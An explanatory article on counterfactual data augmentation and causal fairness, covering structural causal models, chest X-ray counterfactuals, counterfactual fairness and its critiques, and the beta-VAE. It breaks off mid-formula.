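# Counterfactual data augmentation and fairness with causal generative models

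## What a counterfactual is and why one would add it to training data

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way to weaken unwanted correlations in a training set. A generative model, which is a program trained to produce data resembling its training data, takes a real record and produces a counterfactual, the version that would have existed if one attribute had been different. For example, the record might be a chest X-ray and the attribute the patient's sex. Researchers add the counterfactuals to the training set so that a classifier learns from combinations of attributes the original data lacked. They also use counterfactuals to study fairness, by testing whether a prediction about a person would change if the person's sex or race were different.

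### The missing pictures

CheXpert is a large public collection of labelled chest X-rays from Stanford. One of its labels is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) resampled the collection so that effusion was correlated with being female. At a "bias level" of 0.95, for instance, 95% of the women in the sample had effusion, compared with 5% of the men. They trained a classifier on each skewed sample and tested it on patients from the original collection. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

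With no bias, the classifier scored 91.4. Its score fell to 86.4 at a bias of 0.8, to 81.8 at 0.95, and to 50.3 at 1, where every woman was ill and every man healthy. The last drop is so large because "ill" and "female" are the same label in that sample, and a network can classify every training example correctly by learning to recognise women.

An average over all patients hides which patients the errors affect, so the slow decline before the collapse is less reassuring than it looks. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two standard networks on 4,975 CheXpert images of women with effusion, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without effusion and men with it. On a test set with equal numbers of each sex within each diagnosis, the networks reached a balanced accuracy of about 66%.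 In the worst of the four groups (sex by diagnosis), accuracy was about 26% for one network and 35% for the other, well below what guessing would achieve.

Networks readily detect sex in medical images. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a linear classifier predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.93 from the internal features of a chest X-ray model that had not been trained to predict it. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) found that networks could also tell men's brain scans from women's, which people mostly cannot do. They also found that sex-skewed training data generally lowered accuracy in the under-represented combinations of sex and Alzheimer's diagnosis.

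But a network that encodes sex does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. In the CheXpert experiment by Achara and colleagues, sex was almost as easy to recover from a network trained on balanced data (AUC 0.909) as from one trained on badly skewed data (0.924), although the balanced network did far better in its worst group. We therefore learn little from checking whether a network encodes sex. A more direct test would be to show the network the same patient with the other sex and see whether the diagnosis changes.

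Collecting more X-rays of men with effusion and women without it is probably the best option where it is possible. But those X-rays would show other people, who differ in age and build and may have been imaged on another scanner. Isolating sex would require an X-ray of the same patient, with the same fluid in the chest, but of the other sex, which is impossible to take. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) makes the corresponding point about treatments, that nobody can test the same patient both treated and untreated. A generative model can estimate the missing image. If the estimate is good, the original diagnosis still applies to it, and adding such images to the training set makes sex less predictive of the label.

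### Structural causal models

Saying what the missing picture would look like requires some account of how the picture came about. The usual one is the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from the equation systems of mid-century econometrics. It is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and its own noise term:

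xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ is the set of direct causes, or parents, of the variable xᵢ, fᵢ is its mechanism, and uᵢ is exogenous noise, the unobserved input that makes individuals with the same measured causes differ. In an X-ray, the noise must account for the shape of the patient's ribs, the tilt of the shoulders and everything else that no column in the dataset records.

A causal graph is a diagram of the equations, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses one with five variables. Age has an arrow to effusion, and effusion has an arrow to the view, because patients with a lot of fluid are less mobile and technicians more often image them lying down than standing. Age, sex, effusion and view all have arrows to the image. A variable's descendants are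 all the variables it affects, directly or through others. In this graph, the descendants of effusion are the view and the image, and the only descendant of sex is the image.

An intervention, written do(A=a), sets the variable A to the value a. In the model, this means replacing the equation for A with the constant a and leaving every other equation unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), uses an espresso machine to show how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The needle of a working gauge indicates the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the gauge and pushes the needle to zero, the pressure stays the same because the reading has no effect on it.

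Two variables can also be correlated without either affecting the other if they share a common cause, called a confounder. In another example from the survey, a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to fairly healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will be correlated with bad outcomes, because the severity of the illness affects both the prescription and the outcome.

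### Three questions, three numbers

Suppose a measurement X depends on an attribute A, which is either 0 or 1, and on noise U:

X = 50 + 10A + U

Suppose half the population has A=1. U averages zero over everyone, but a confounder raises its average to 4 among people with A=1 and lowers it to −4 among people with A=0. One person in this population has A=0 and X=57. Three questions about A=1 each have a different answer.

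Among people observed to have A=1, the average X is 50 + 10 + 4 = 64. This is the mean of the ordinary conditional distribution P(X | A=1), which is what a standard machine-learning model learns.

Forcing A=1 for everybody cuts the link between A and the confounder, so U averages zero again and the average of X is 60. We write the distribution of X under this intervention as P(X | do(A=1)). A randomised experiment could measure it.

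And what would X have been for this person, had A been 1? Pearl's procedure for such a question has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what one observed. Since 57 = 50 + 0 + U, this person has U = 7.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute what follows, keeping the noise. X = 50 + 10 + 7 = 67.

The noise value of 7 makes the answer specific to this person. If the third step instead used new noise drawn from the population, it would give the interventional answer, an average of 60, which describes the population rather than this person. With images, the same mistake would produce a realistic X-ray of someone else.

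The example assumes that the equation is known. Someone who had only the data and didn't know about the confounder would compare the group averages, 64 and 46, and conclude that A adds 18. They would then calculate the counterfactual as 75, when the correct value is 67. Methods for images mostly assume that there are no unobserved confounders. Xing and colleagues also make this assumption, though they consider it likely to be false in real data, and it cannot be tested directly with observational data.

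Abduction also gets harder when the observation doesn't determine the noise exactly. If we knew only that X was above 55, U could be anything above 5, and the counterfactual could be any value above 65. In general, abduction yields a probability distribution over the noise. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as the most computationally demanding of the three steps, and as an inverse problem, because the model runs from noise to data and abduction runs from data to noise. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, abduction has to explain 50,176 values without a known equation.

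Applying this to sex or age is odd, because no doctor can set either one. Xing and colleagues read do(sex) as a question about how this radiograph would look if the patient were of a different sex, and they explicitly do not mean a physical action. That reading is enough to define a counterfactual image, but whether it is enough to define fair treatment is a harder question.

### Other uses of the word

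Many papers on medical images use "counterfactual" for any altered version of an image that keeps the patient recognisable, such as a scan with a lesion painted in. A plainer term for this is "image edit". Ibrahim and colleagues call these edits "image counterfactuals" and reserve "causal counterfactual" for an image that follows from an intervention in a structural causal model.

An edit and a causal counterfactual can differ even when both images look flawless. Suppose one adds fluid (an effusion) to the X-ray of a standing patient. An edit that changes only the fluid leaves the patient standing. In the graph above, effusion affects the view, so the causal counterfactual may show the patient lying down, with the whole image changed to match. Sex affects only the image in that graph, so a good edit of sex has the same target as the causal counterfactual. To reach it, the generator must leave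 age and disease unchanged.

The term "counterfactual explanation" has a different meaning again, and refers to the smallest change to an input that would flip a system's output. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed such explanations as a way for people to understand and contest automated decisions.

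*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) does this for brain scans and skin lesions. The method starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased. It identifies the pixels in the second image that were sufficient for the diseased classification, then shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until its classification changes. The result need not look like any real disease. The purpose is to expose flaws in the classifier, so the method succeeds even if a medically meaningless smudge changes the output from "no tumour" to "tumour". "Causal" in the title refers to the effect of pixels on the classifier's output, and the model has no equation for the patient's anatomy.

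This makes such images risky as training data. A smudged image of a healthy brain still shows a healthy brain, so adding it with the label "tumour" would teach a model the same mistake it revealed.

A counterfactual explanation minimises the change to the input, whereas Pearl's definition minimises the change to the model, replacing one equation whatever the consequences. Pearl illustrates this with a stock example from philosophy, the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world in which Nixon pressed the button but someone had disconnected the switch would resemble ours much more closely, because there would have been no war. But disconnecting the switch is an extra change that pressing the button does not require, so under Pearl's definition the switch stays connected and the war follows.

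### Models that can produce the picture

One can write down the mechanism for a number like X and solve for the noise, but for images a neural network has to serve as the mechanism. The main families of these networks differ in how well they can recover the noise from an image.

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of latent variables (quantities the model infers from the data), and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The encoder performs approximate abduction.

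In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into images, and a second learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. The second network's output is used to train the first. This design has no built-in way to recover the random numbers from an image, so ImageCFGen, which *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses to illustrate the three steps, includes an encoder to do this for the abduction step.

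A diffusion model learns to remove noise that developers have gradually added to images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Running a deterministic version of this process in reverse turns a real image into noise. Xing and colleagues argue that noise recovered this way keeps traces of the original image, which is a problem if those traces include the attribute one meant to change.

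A flow is a chain of invertible functions from noise to data, so in principle one can recover the noise exactly. In flow matching, a newer variant, a network learns a velocity at each point between noise and images. Following the velocities toward the images generates an image, and following them in reverse performs abduction. Xing and colleagues apply flow matching to X-rays that an encoder has already compressed, which makes high resolution computationally practical, but any detail the encoder discards cannot be recovered.

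### Two group measures of fairness

Adding counterfactuals is supposed to make a classifier fairer, and two common ways of checking this don't use counterfactuals. Let A be the sensitive attribute, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of each prediction across groups: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same true label: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1), for y=0 and for y=1. In a clinic, equalised odds means that ill men and ill women have the same chance of a correct diagnosis, and that healthy men and women have the same chance of a false alarm.

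Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict whenever a condition is more common in one group. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men are ill. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, since it flags 30% of the women and 10% of the men. It could reach parity only by missing ill women or flagging healthy men, which makes parity a strange target for diagnosis. Parity makes more sense in hiring, where the "true" labels may be past managers' judgements, because a classifier can satisfy equalised odds perfectly while reproducing any prejudice in those judgements.

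Both criteria compare rates across groups, so either can hold while individual predictions still depend on sex. If being female turns some patients' results from negative to positive and an equal number from positive to negative, the changes cancel out and the rates match. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's prediction would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different.

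## Counterfactual fairness: the definition, predictors that meet it, and objections

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote this requirement as an equation. Let Ŷ(a) be the prediction a person would receive if the sensitive attribute A were set to a, and let X be the person's other measured features. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X=x, A=a)

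for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take.

Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. The left side is the ordinary prediction, and the right side is the prediction from the person's counterfactual features, which come from abduction, action and prediction as before.

In the earlier equation X = 50 + 10A + U, the person with A=0 and X=57 has noise U=7. With A=1, this person's X would have been 67. The predictor Ŷ = X gives 57 in the actual case and 67 in the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair. The predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair because it gives 7 in both cases.

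A second person has A=1 and X=57, so their noise is −3. Ŷ = U therefore gives two people with identical X very different predictions. The definition allows this, even though it looks like discrimination, because A contributed 10 points to the second person's X and nothing to the first's. Counterfactual fairness compares each person only with their own counterfactual, not with other people who have the same features.

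A weaker rule would only require P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=a)) to be the same for every a. Kusner and colleagues reject it because it constrains only an average, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they can under the group measures. But their own definition does not require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair.

### Predictors that pass

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A.

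To prove this, let W be a non-descendant of A. The model computes W from the equations and noise of W and its ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). A is not one of those ancestors, because W is not a descendant of A. An intervention on A replaces only the equation for A, so for any given U, W has the same value whether A is set to a or a′. Both sides of the definition also use the same distribution of U, the one inferred from X=x and A=a. The non-descendants therefore have the same joint distribution on both sides, so the prediction, which is a function of them, also has the same distribution on both sides.

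The noise terms are also non-descendants of A, since nothing in the model affects them, so Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair. The converse of the lemma is false, because a counterfactually fair predictor may use a descendant of A if the influence of A cancels out. For example, X − 10A uses both X and A but equals 50 + U.

There is a loophole if A has causes. If race is the sensitive attribute and the mother's race is one of its causes, then the mother's race is a non-descendant of A, and a predictor can use it under the lemma. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of sensitive attributes is wrong and should also include the mother's race.

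### Why deleting the attribute fails

Withholding A from the predictor, a common precaution called fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. The predictor Ŷ = X never uses A, yet we have just seen that it is not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. In symbols, let A be race, U aggressiveness, X the preference for red and Y the accident rate, with

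X = αA + βU and Y = γU

A linear regression of Y on X alone produces a multiple of X, which contains αA, so the prediction changes with race. A regression on both X and A produces

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

which doesn't change with race. The insurer needs to know the driver's race in order to subtract its effect on the choice of car.

However, including A does not always solve the problem. Suppose a university predicts its students' later success, and employers discriminate by gender, so gender affects success directly: Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A then also learns the term ηA, so its prediction again depends on gender. It is safer to infer U first and then predict from U without A.

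### Three levels of assumption

How to obtain U depends on how much one is willing to assume about the causal model. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

At level 1, the predictor uses only measured features that are not descendants of A. This requires knowing which features A affects, but no equations. Race and sex come early in life and affect much of what follows, so few or no measured features may qualify.

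Level 2 adds latent variables U, such as a student's knowledge, which the modeller assumes cause the measured features. The model specifies probability distributions rather than exact equations, so the modeller infers a distribution P(U | x, a) for each person.

At level 3, every measured variable equals a function of its parents plus an error term, V = f(pa) + e. Subtracting the fitted function from the measured value gives e exactly, and the predictor takes e as an input. The scalar example is a level 3 model.

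The stronger assumptions let the predictor use more information, but data cannot confirm them. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even with experimental data on every variable. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe the parts of a model that cannot be tested as conjecture.

Given a causal model, their training algorithm has four steps.

1. For each training record, draw several samples of U from P(U | x, a).
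2. Replace the record with that many copies, each containing one sampled value of U.
3. Train a predictor of y on the sampled U and any measured non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from x and a, and report the average prediction over it.

The predictor in step 3 doesn't take A as an input, but steps 1 and 4 require A to infer U. An organisation that doesn't record race therefore cannot use the algorithm to make its predictions fair with respect to race.

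### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their grade-point average before law school and their entrance exam score. Race and sex were the sensitive attributes. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

They could not build a level 1 predictor, because they judged that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the exam score. For level 2, they assumed that a latent variable, knowledge, affects the earlier grades, the exam score and the first-year grade, and that race and sex affect all three too. For level 3, they predicted the earlier grades and the exam score from race and sex, and kept the residuals, the parts left unexplained. The table gives each predictor's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical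 size of its mistakes.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, exam score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, exam score | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of earlier grades and exam score | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The level 3 predictor's error is about 5% higher than the full predictor's. The comparison doesn't include a predictor that gives every student the same grade, which would also be counterfactually fair. Without that predictor's error, we can't tell how much of the useful information the other two kept.

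To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the level 2 model was correct and used it to generate each student's features under a different race or sex. Predictions from the full and unaware predictors changed when race changed, though the unaware predictor's changed less. Both predictors' outputs barely changed with sex, because the fitted model gave sex almost no effect on the earlier grades or the exam score. The experiment shows how the method behaves if the causal model is right, but it could not have revealed errors in that model.

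### Allowing some routes and blocking others

The definition rules out any influence of A on the prediction, including influence that passes through the true outcome. Suppose being female raises the risk of a disease. A perfectly accurate diagnosis would then satisfy equalised odds but violate counterfactual fairness, since some women who are ill would have been healthy as men. For such cases, researchers use path-specific versions of the definition, which rule out influence along some causal paths from A to the prediction and allow it along others.

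The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, and the overall difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Kusner and colleagues consider this effect of sex on admission acceptable if applicants chose their departments themselves. Their path-specific definition holds the department at its actual value while changing A, so that only a direct effect of sex on admission counts as unfair.

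Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable like department choice "resolving". Discrimination is unresolved if some path leads from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that the joint distribution of the data is generally not enough to determine whether a predictor discriminates in this way. Two causal graphs can generate the same distribution, and the best predictor for it may show unresolved discrimination in one graph but not the other. Demographic parity and equalised odds depend only on this distribution, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

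They also propose a more permissive rule, which allows every route except those through named proxies for A, such as a person's name. Let P be the proxy and suppose that

X = α_X A + βP + N and R = λ_P P + λ_X X

where N is noise and R is the prediction. Forcing P to the value p contributes (λ_P + λ_X β)p to the prediction. Choosing λ_P = −λ_X β makes this zero, so the name no longer has any overall effect, although race can still influence the prediction through X.

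To calculate a path-specific counterfactual, one uses different values of the same variable in different equations. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the score on an entrance test, and preparation also affects the score. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but not through the direct path from opportunities to the score, which could reflect access to coaching. To change race along that path alone, one recomputes opportunities under the other race and uses the new value in the equation for the test score, but leaves preparation unchanged. The admission decision then uses the new score and the applicant's actual race. The policy meets the fairness criterion if the admission rate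 among applicants with the same recorded features stays the same.

Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), limit the size of the unfair effect instead of requiring it to vanish for every person. They fit the model that makes the data most likely, subject to a bound on the effect along the forbidden paths. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world". As *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) recounts, Nabi and Shpitser themselves pointed out that this makes the model difficult to use on new cases, such as new job applicants, who still come from the actual world. Nabi and Benkeser, in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), derived exact formulas for the most accurate predictor under such a limit, which adjust the unconstrained predictor. Chiappa (2019) stayed closer to the individual-level definition and extended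 it to chosen paths.

None of these methods can determine which causal paths are unfair. Whether the admissions figures count as discrimination depends on whether a woman's choice of department was free or a product of her upbringing, and that is a disputed question about society.

### When the causal model is wrong

A predictor is fair only relative to a causal model, so an error in the model can make it unfair without any visible sign. In the scalar example, someone who overlooked the confounder would estimate each person's noise as X minus their group's average, which is 46 for A=0 and 64 for A=1. For the person with A=0 and X=57, the estimate is 57 − 46 = 11, but in the true counterfactual, with A=1 and X=67, it is 67 − 64 = 3. A predictor built on this estimate would lower the person's score by 8 because A changed, yet it would look balanced because its average score would be zero in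 both groups.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a hidden common cause of two features can undermine counterfactual fairness. In the law school data, family income might raise both the earlier grades and the exam score. A model that omits income will overestimate the influence of the grades on the exam score, and will then misestimate the influence of race too.

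They first built a fair predictor from a model without the confounder. They then fitted a second model in which the error terms for earlier grades and exam score had a correlation p, and used it to generate "true" counterfactuals. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictor's outputs for the real and counterfactual students. Because p can't be determined from the data, they repeated the calculation across a range of values. An expert then has to judge whether a correlation strong enough to cause serious unfairness is plausible. For problems with more than two confounded features, they devised an algorithm that searches for the combination of correlations, within a set limit, that produces the most unfairness.

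In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly until p was about 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the last rise is a numerical artefact. At every correlation they tried, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary ones, one with access to race and one without. That is encouraging, but they measured unfairness differently for the ordinary predictors, using the distance between their outputs and the fair predictor's rather than how much their outputs would change under a counterfactual.

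Researchers sometimes doubt the arrows in their causal graph. If they can list a few plausible causal models, they can train one predictor to be approximately fair under all of them, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues did in 2017. They can also learn the graph from data, but algorithms usually recover only part of it, because graphs that differ in the direction of some arrows can imply the same statistical independences.

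*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to work with such an incomplete graph. The method sorts the features into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which descend from A in some of the compatible graphs but not in others. The strict version of the predictor uses only the definite non-descendants, and a relaxed version adds the possible descendants.

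They tested both versions on simulated data from 100 random graphs with ten variables each. A predictor that used everything had an average unfairness of 0.288 (here the absolute difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions) and an error of 0.621. The strict version reduced unfairness to zero but raised the error to 1.137. The relaxed version had an unfairness of 0.023 and an error of 1.031, so including the doubtful features added little unfairness and recovered a little accuracy. Even a predictor given the true graph had an error of 1.065, so most of the increase in error came from requiring fairness, not from uncertainty about the arrows.

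Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing in the graph causes A, every other feature is either a definite descendant of A or a definite non-descendant, even if many arrows elsewhere remain undirected. This is a reasonable assumption for sex, since neither education nor salary can cause it. In records of 395 secondary-school students, their algorithm identified study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends as effects of sex. Leaving these features out raised the error in predicted mathematics grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. But the method assumes that there are no hidden confounders, so it doesn't protect against the problem that Kilbertus and colleagues studied.

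### Whether sex and race can be changed on their own

Everything so far treats A as a variable that one can set while leaving the rest of the model intact. This relies on modularity, the assumption in causal models that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex and race, because many of the supposed effects of sex are parts of what sex is as a social category.

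They distinguish causing something, as a thrown rock causes a window to break, from constituting it, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. Their main analogy is a causal diagram of religion, with arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection and to Sunday Mass. If an intervention made all Catholics attend synagogue on Saturdays, modularity would imply that being Catholic kept its current meaning and all its other effects. That seems wrong, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

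They apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. They call mathematics "a male-y thing" and argue that the expectation that women will study something else is part of the social meaning of being a woman. Holding the department fixed therefore doesn't separate sex from its effects.

To show why this matters for fairness, they imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because people aren't treated differently in other parts of life for their earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because people are treated differently by sex in other parts of life, but the causal diagram shows that treatment as an effect of sex, separate from sex itself.

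If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, path-specific fairness is affected most, since it depends on separating the causal paths. The basic definition is easier to defend because it changes the attribute of one person in a society that otherwise stays the same, and one person's change need not alter what the category means. They accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who skips Mass does, but reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relations in society, and that at that level the category and its features are not distinct things. The disagreement is largely about whether a fairness test needs such general relations or only a credible account of one applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a category, but do not give a procedure for building a predictor from one.

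Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a modeller must believe about race to treat it as something that can be changed. Their example is the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission". Someone who thinks races don't exist has nothing to change. If history and unequal power create racial categories, as others think, it is hard to vary one person's race while everything else about her stays fixed. The calculation fits most easily with the view that race is a biological trait, which they regard as scientifically outdated. They also point out that every causal graph reflects somebody's standpoint, and that reasonable graphs can differ on whether one variable depends on another. They offer a checklist for developers rather than a ban. Its questions include which theory of race the developers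 have adopted, why, and what is lost when they turn race into a variable.

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They called it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and described an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, experimenters already randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this defence because deciding what counts as perceived race still requires a view of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments contain the same mistake as the causal diagrams.

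The proxy rule that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017 avoids part of the dispute. They proposed it because interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceptualise, whereas a name or a visual feature can be changed. The result is narrower, since a hiring system that ignores names may still penalise applicants for having attended poor schools.

Medical imaging researchers tend to read the intervention narrowly too. For Xing and colleagues, do(sex) concerns only how the X-ray would look, not how the patient's life would have gone, so most of the social objection doesn't apply. This reading also limits what the test can find. Researchers can use a changed X-ray to check whether a classifier responds to visible signs of sex, but not whether doctors referred women for imaging later than men or missed the disease more often in women when labelling the training data.

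Some of the difficulty remains even with images. Someone has to decide whether the male version of a female patient should be taller, and in practice the generator copies whatever differences its training data contain. The question is harder with photographs of faces, where long hair and make-up are associated with sex by convention. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask whether such features are effects of sex or part of it.

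### What the constraint costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that even if the counterfactuals are meaningful and the graph is correct, enforcing causal fairness will usually produce bad decisions, including by the standards of people who care about the disadvantaged group.

They study decisions with a limited number of places, such as college admissions. Each stakeholder values an admitted applicant at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group. Stakeholders may disagree about the size of λ. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the limit on places is better for every stakeholder.

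A constructed example shows how this can happen. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants. The majority group has 60 strong applicants and 60 weak ones, and the minority group has 30 strong and 50 weak. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 50%. A lottery, which is counterfactually fair, admits 40 minority students and produces 68 graduates on average. The college could instead admit 55 strong majority applicants, all 30 strong minority applicants and 15 weak minority applicants. It would have 45 minority students and could expect 84 graduates, so anyone who values graduates, diversity or both would prefer the second policy.

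The theorem covers more than lotteries. For almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific version is strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for two related definitions, which require equal treatment of applicants who would have the same outcomes if admitted. One assumption is that all stakeholders rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting. Another is that the values of applicants are spread smoothly, without large clumps at a single value.

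A second theorem explains why the fair policy may have to be a lottery. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. Fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, taken over the scores they might have had there. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance, since no one has a higher one. Every remaining applicant must also match an average over that group, so all applicants have the same chance. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the best policy under either counterfactual fairness or the path-specific version was a lottery.

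The result depends on race affecting people's scores by varying and unpredictable amounts. If it shifted every score by the same constant c, a policy with admission thresholds c points apart would be fair and would still select by score. In the scalar example, where A adds 10 to everyone, admitting people whose U exceeds some threshold is such a policy. The dominance theorem doesn't cover constant shifts, because it requires an applicant's actual and counterfactual values to vary together smoothly, and with a constant shift one determines the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare in practice. But anyone who builds a level 3 model with additive errors has assumed something close to one, so the lottery result is a weaker objection to the law school predictor than it first appears. It is still a reason to question whether the additive model was realistic.

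One can also object to the choice of stakeholders, because their preferences concern only who gets in and who graduates. This leaves out anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for an applicant's race to change the decision, and who may accept fewer graduates to prevent this. Nilforoshan and colleagues take the opposite view, that a college should state which outcomes it wants and pursue them directly. They admit that this is difficult, because the college would have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people prefer.

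The lottery theorem still lets decisions vary with any observed feature that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. In their admissions example, if the college also recorded age and race had no effect on age, it could admit applicants by age. Admitting by age would be absurd, but relying on an unaffected feature makes sense when diagnosing from images. In the X-ray graph of Xing and colleagues, sex has no effect on whether there is fluid around the lungs, so a counterfactually fair classifier may base its diagnosis entirely on the fluid. However, an X-ray doesn't record fluid as a separate feature, only pixels that sex and disease jointly affect.

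## Learning representations with one part for each causal factor

A structural causal model of X-rays has variables such as sex and effusion (fluid in the chest), but an X-ray file contains only pixel values. Setting one pixel to white adds a white dot to the image but doesn't show how the X-ray would look with more fluid. To compute a counterfactual, a model therefore needs to describe the image in terms of the factors that produced it.

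Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write an image as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the Sᵢ are causal variables and G is an unknown nonlinear function. In one of their examples, a finger moves an object, which changes only a few causal variables but many pixels. A change in lighting can alter every pixel.

In the law school study, the columns of the table were already the variables. With images, someone has to supply the variables or a model has to find them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls the second task causal representation learning and distinguishes it from causal discovery, the task of finding the arrows between known variables.

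### The β-VAE

Early attempts tried to find the factors without labels. The aim was a disentangled representation, a learned code in which each part corresponds to one underlying factor, so that changing one number might change the lighting and nothing else. The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced in *β-VAE*. It is a variational autoencoder with one extra setting, β. For each image x, training maximises

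E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over the latent variables z, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given a sample of z.

The second term penalizes information in the code. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and p(z) is a fixed prior in which the latents are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty would be zero if the encoder returned the prior for every image, but then the code would contain nothing about the image. For one latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of about 2.3.

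With β = 1 this is an ordinary variational autoencoder. A larger β makes information more expensive, which was supposed to push the latents towards independence. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows why this also has a drawback. Averaged over all images, the KL term equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

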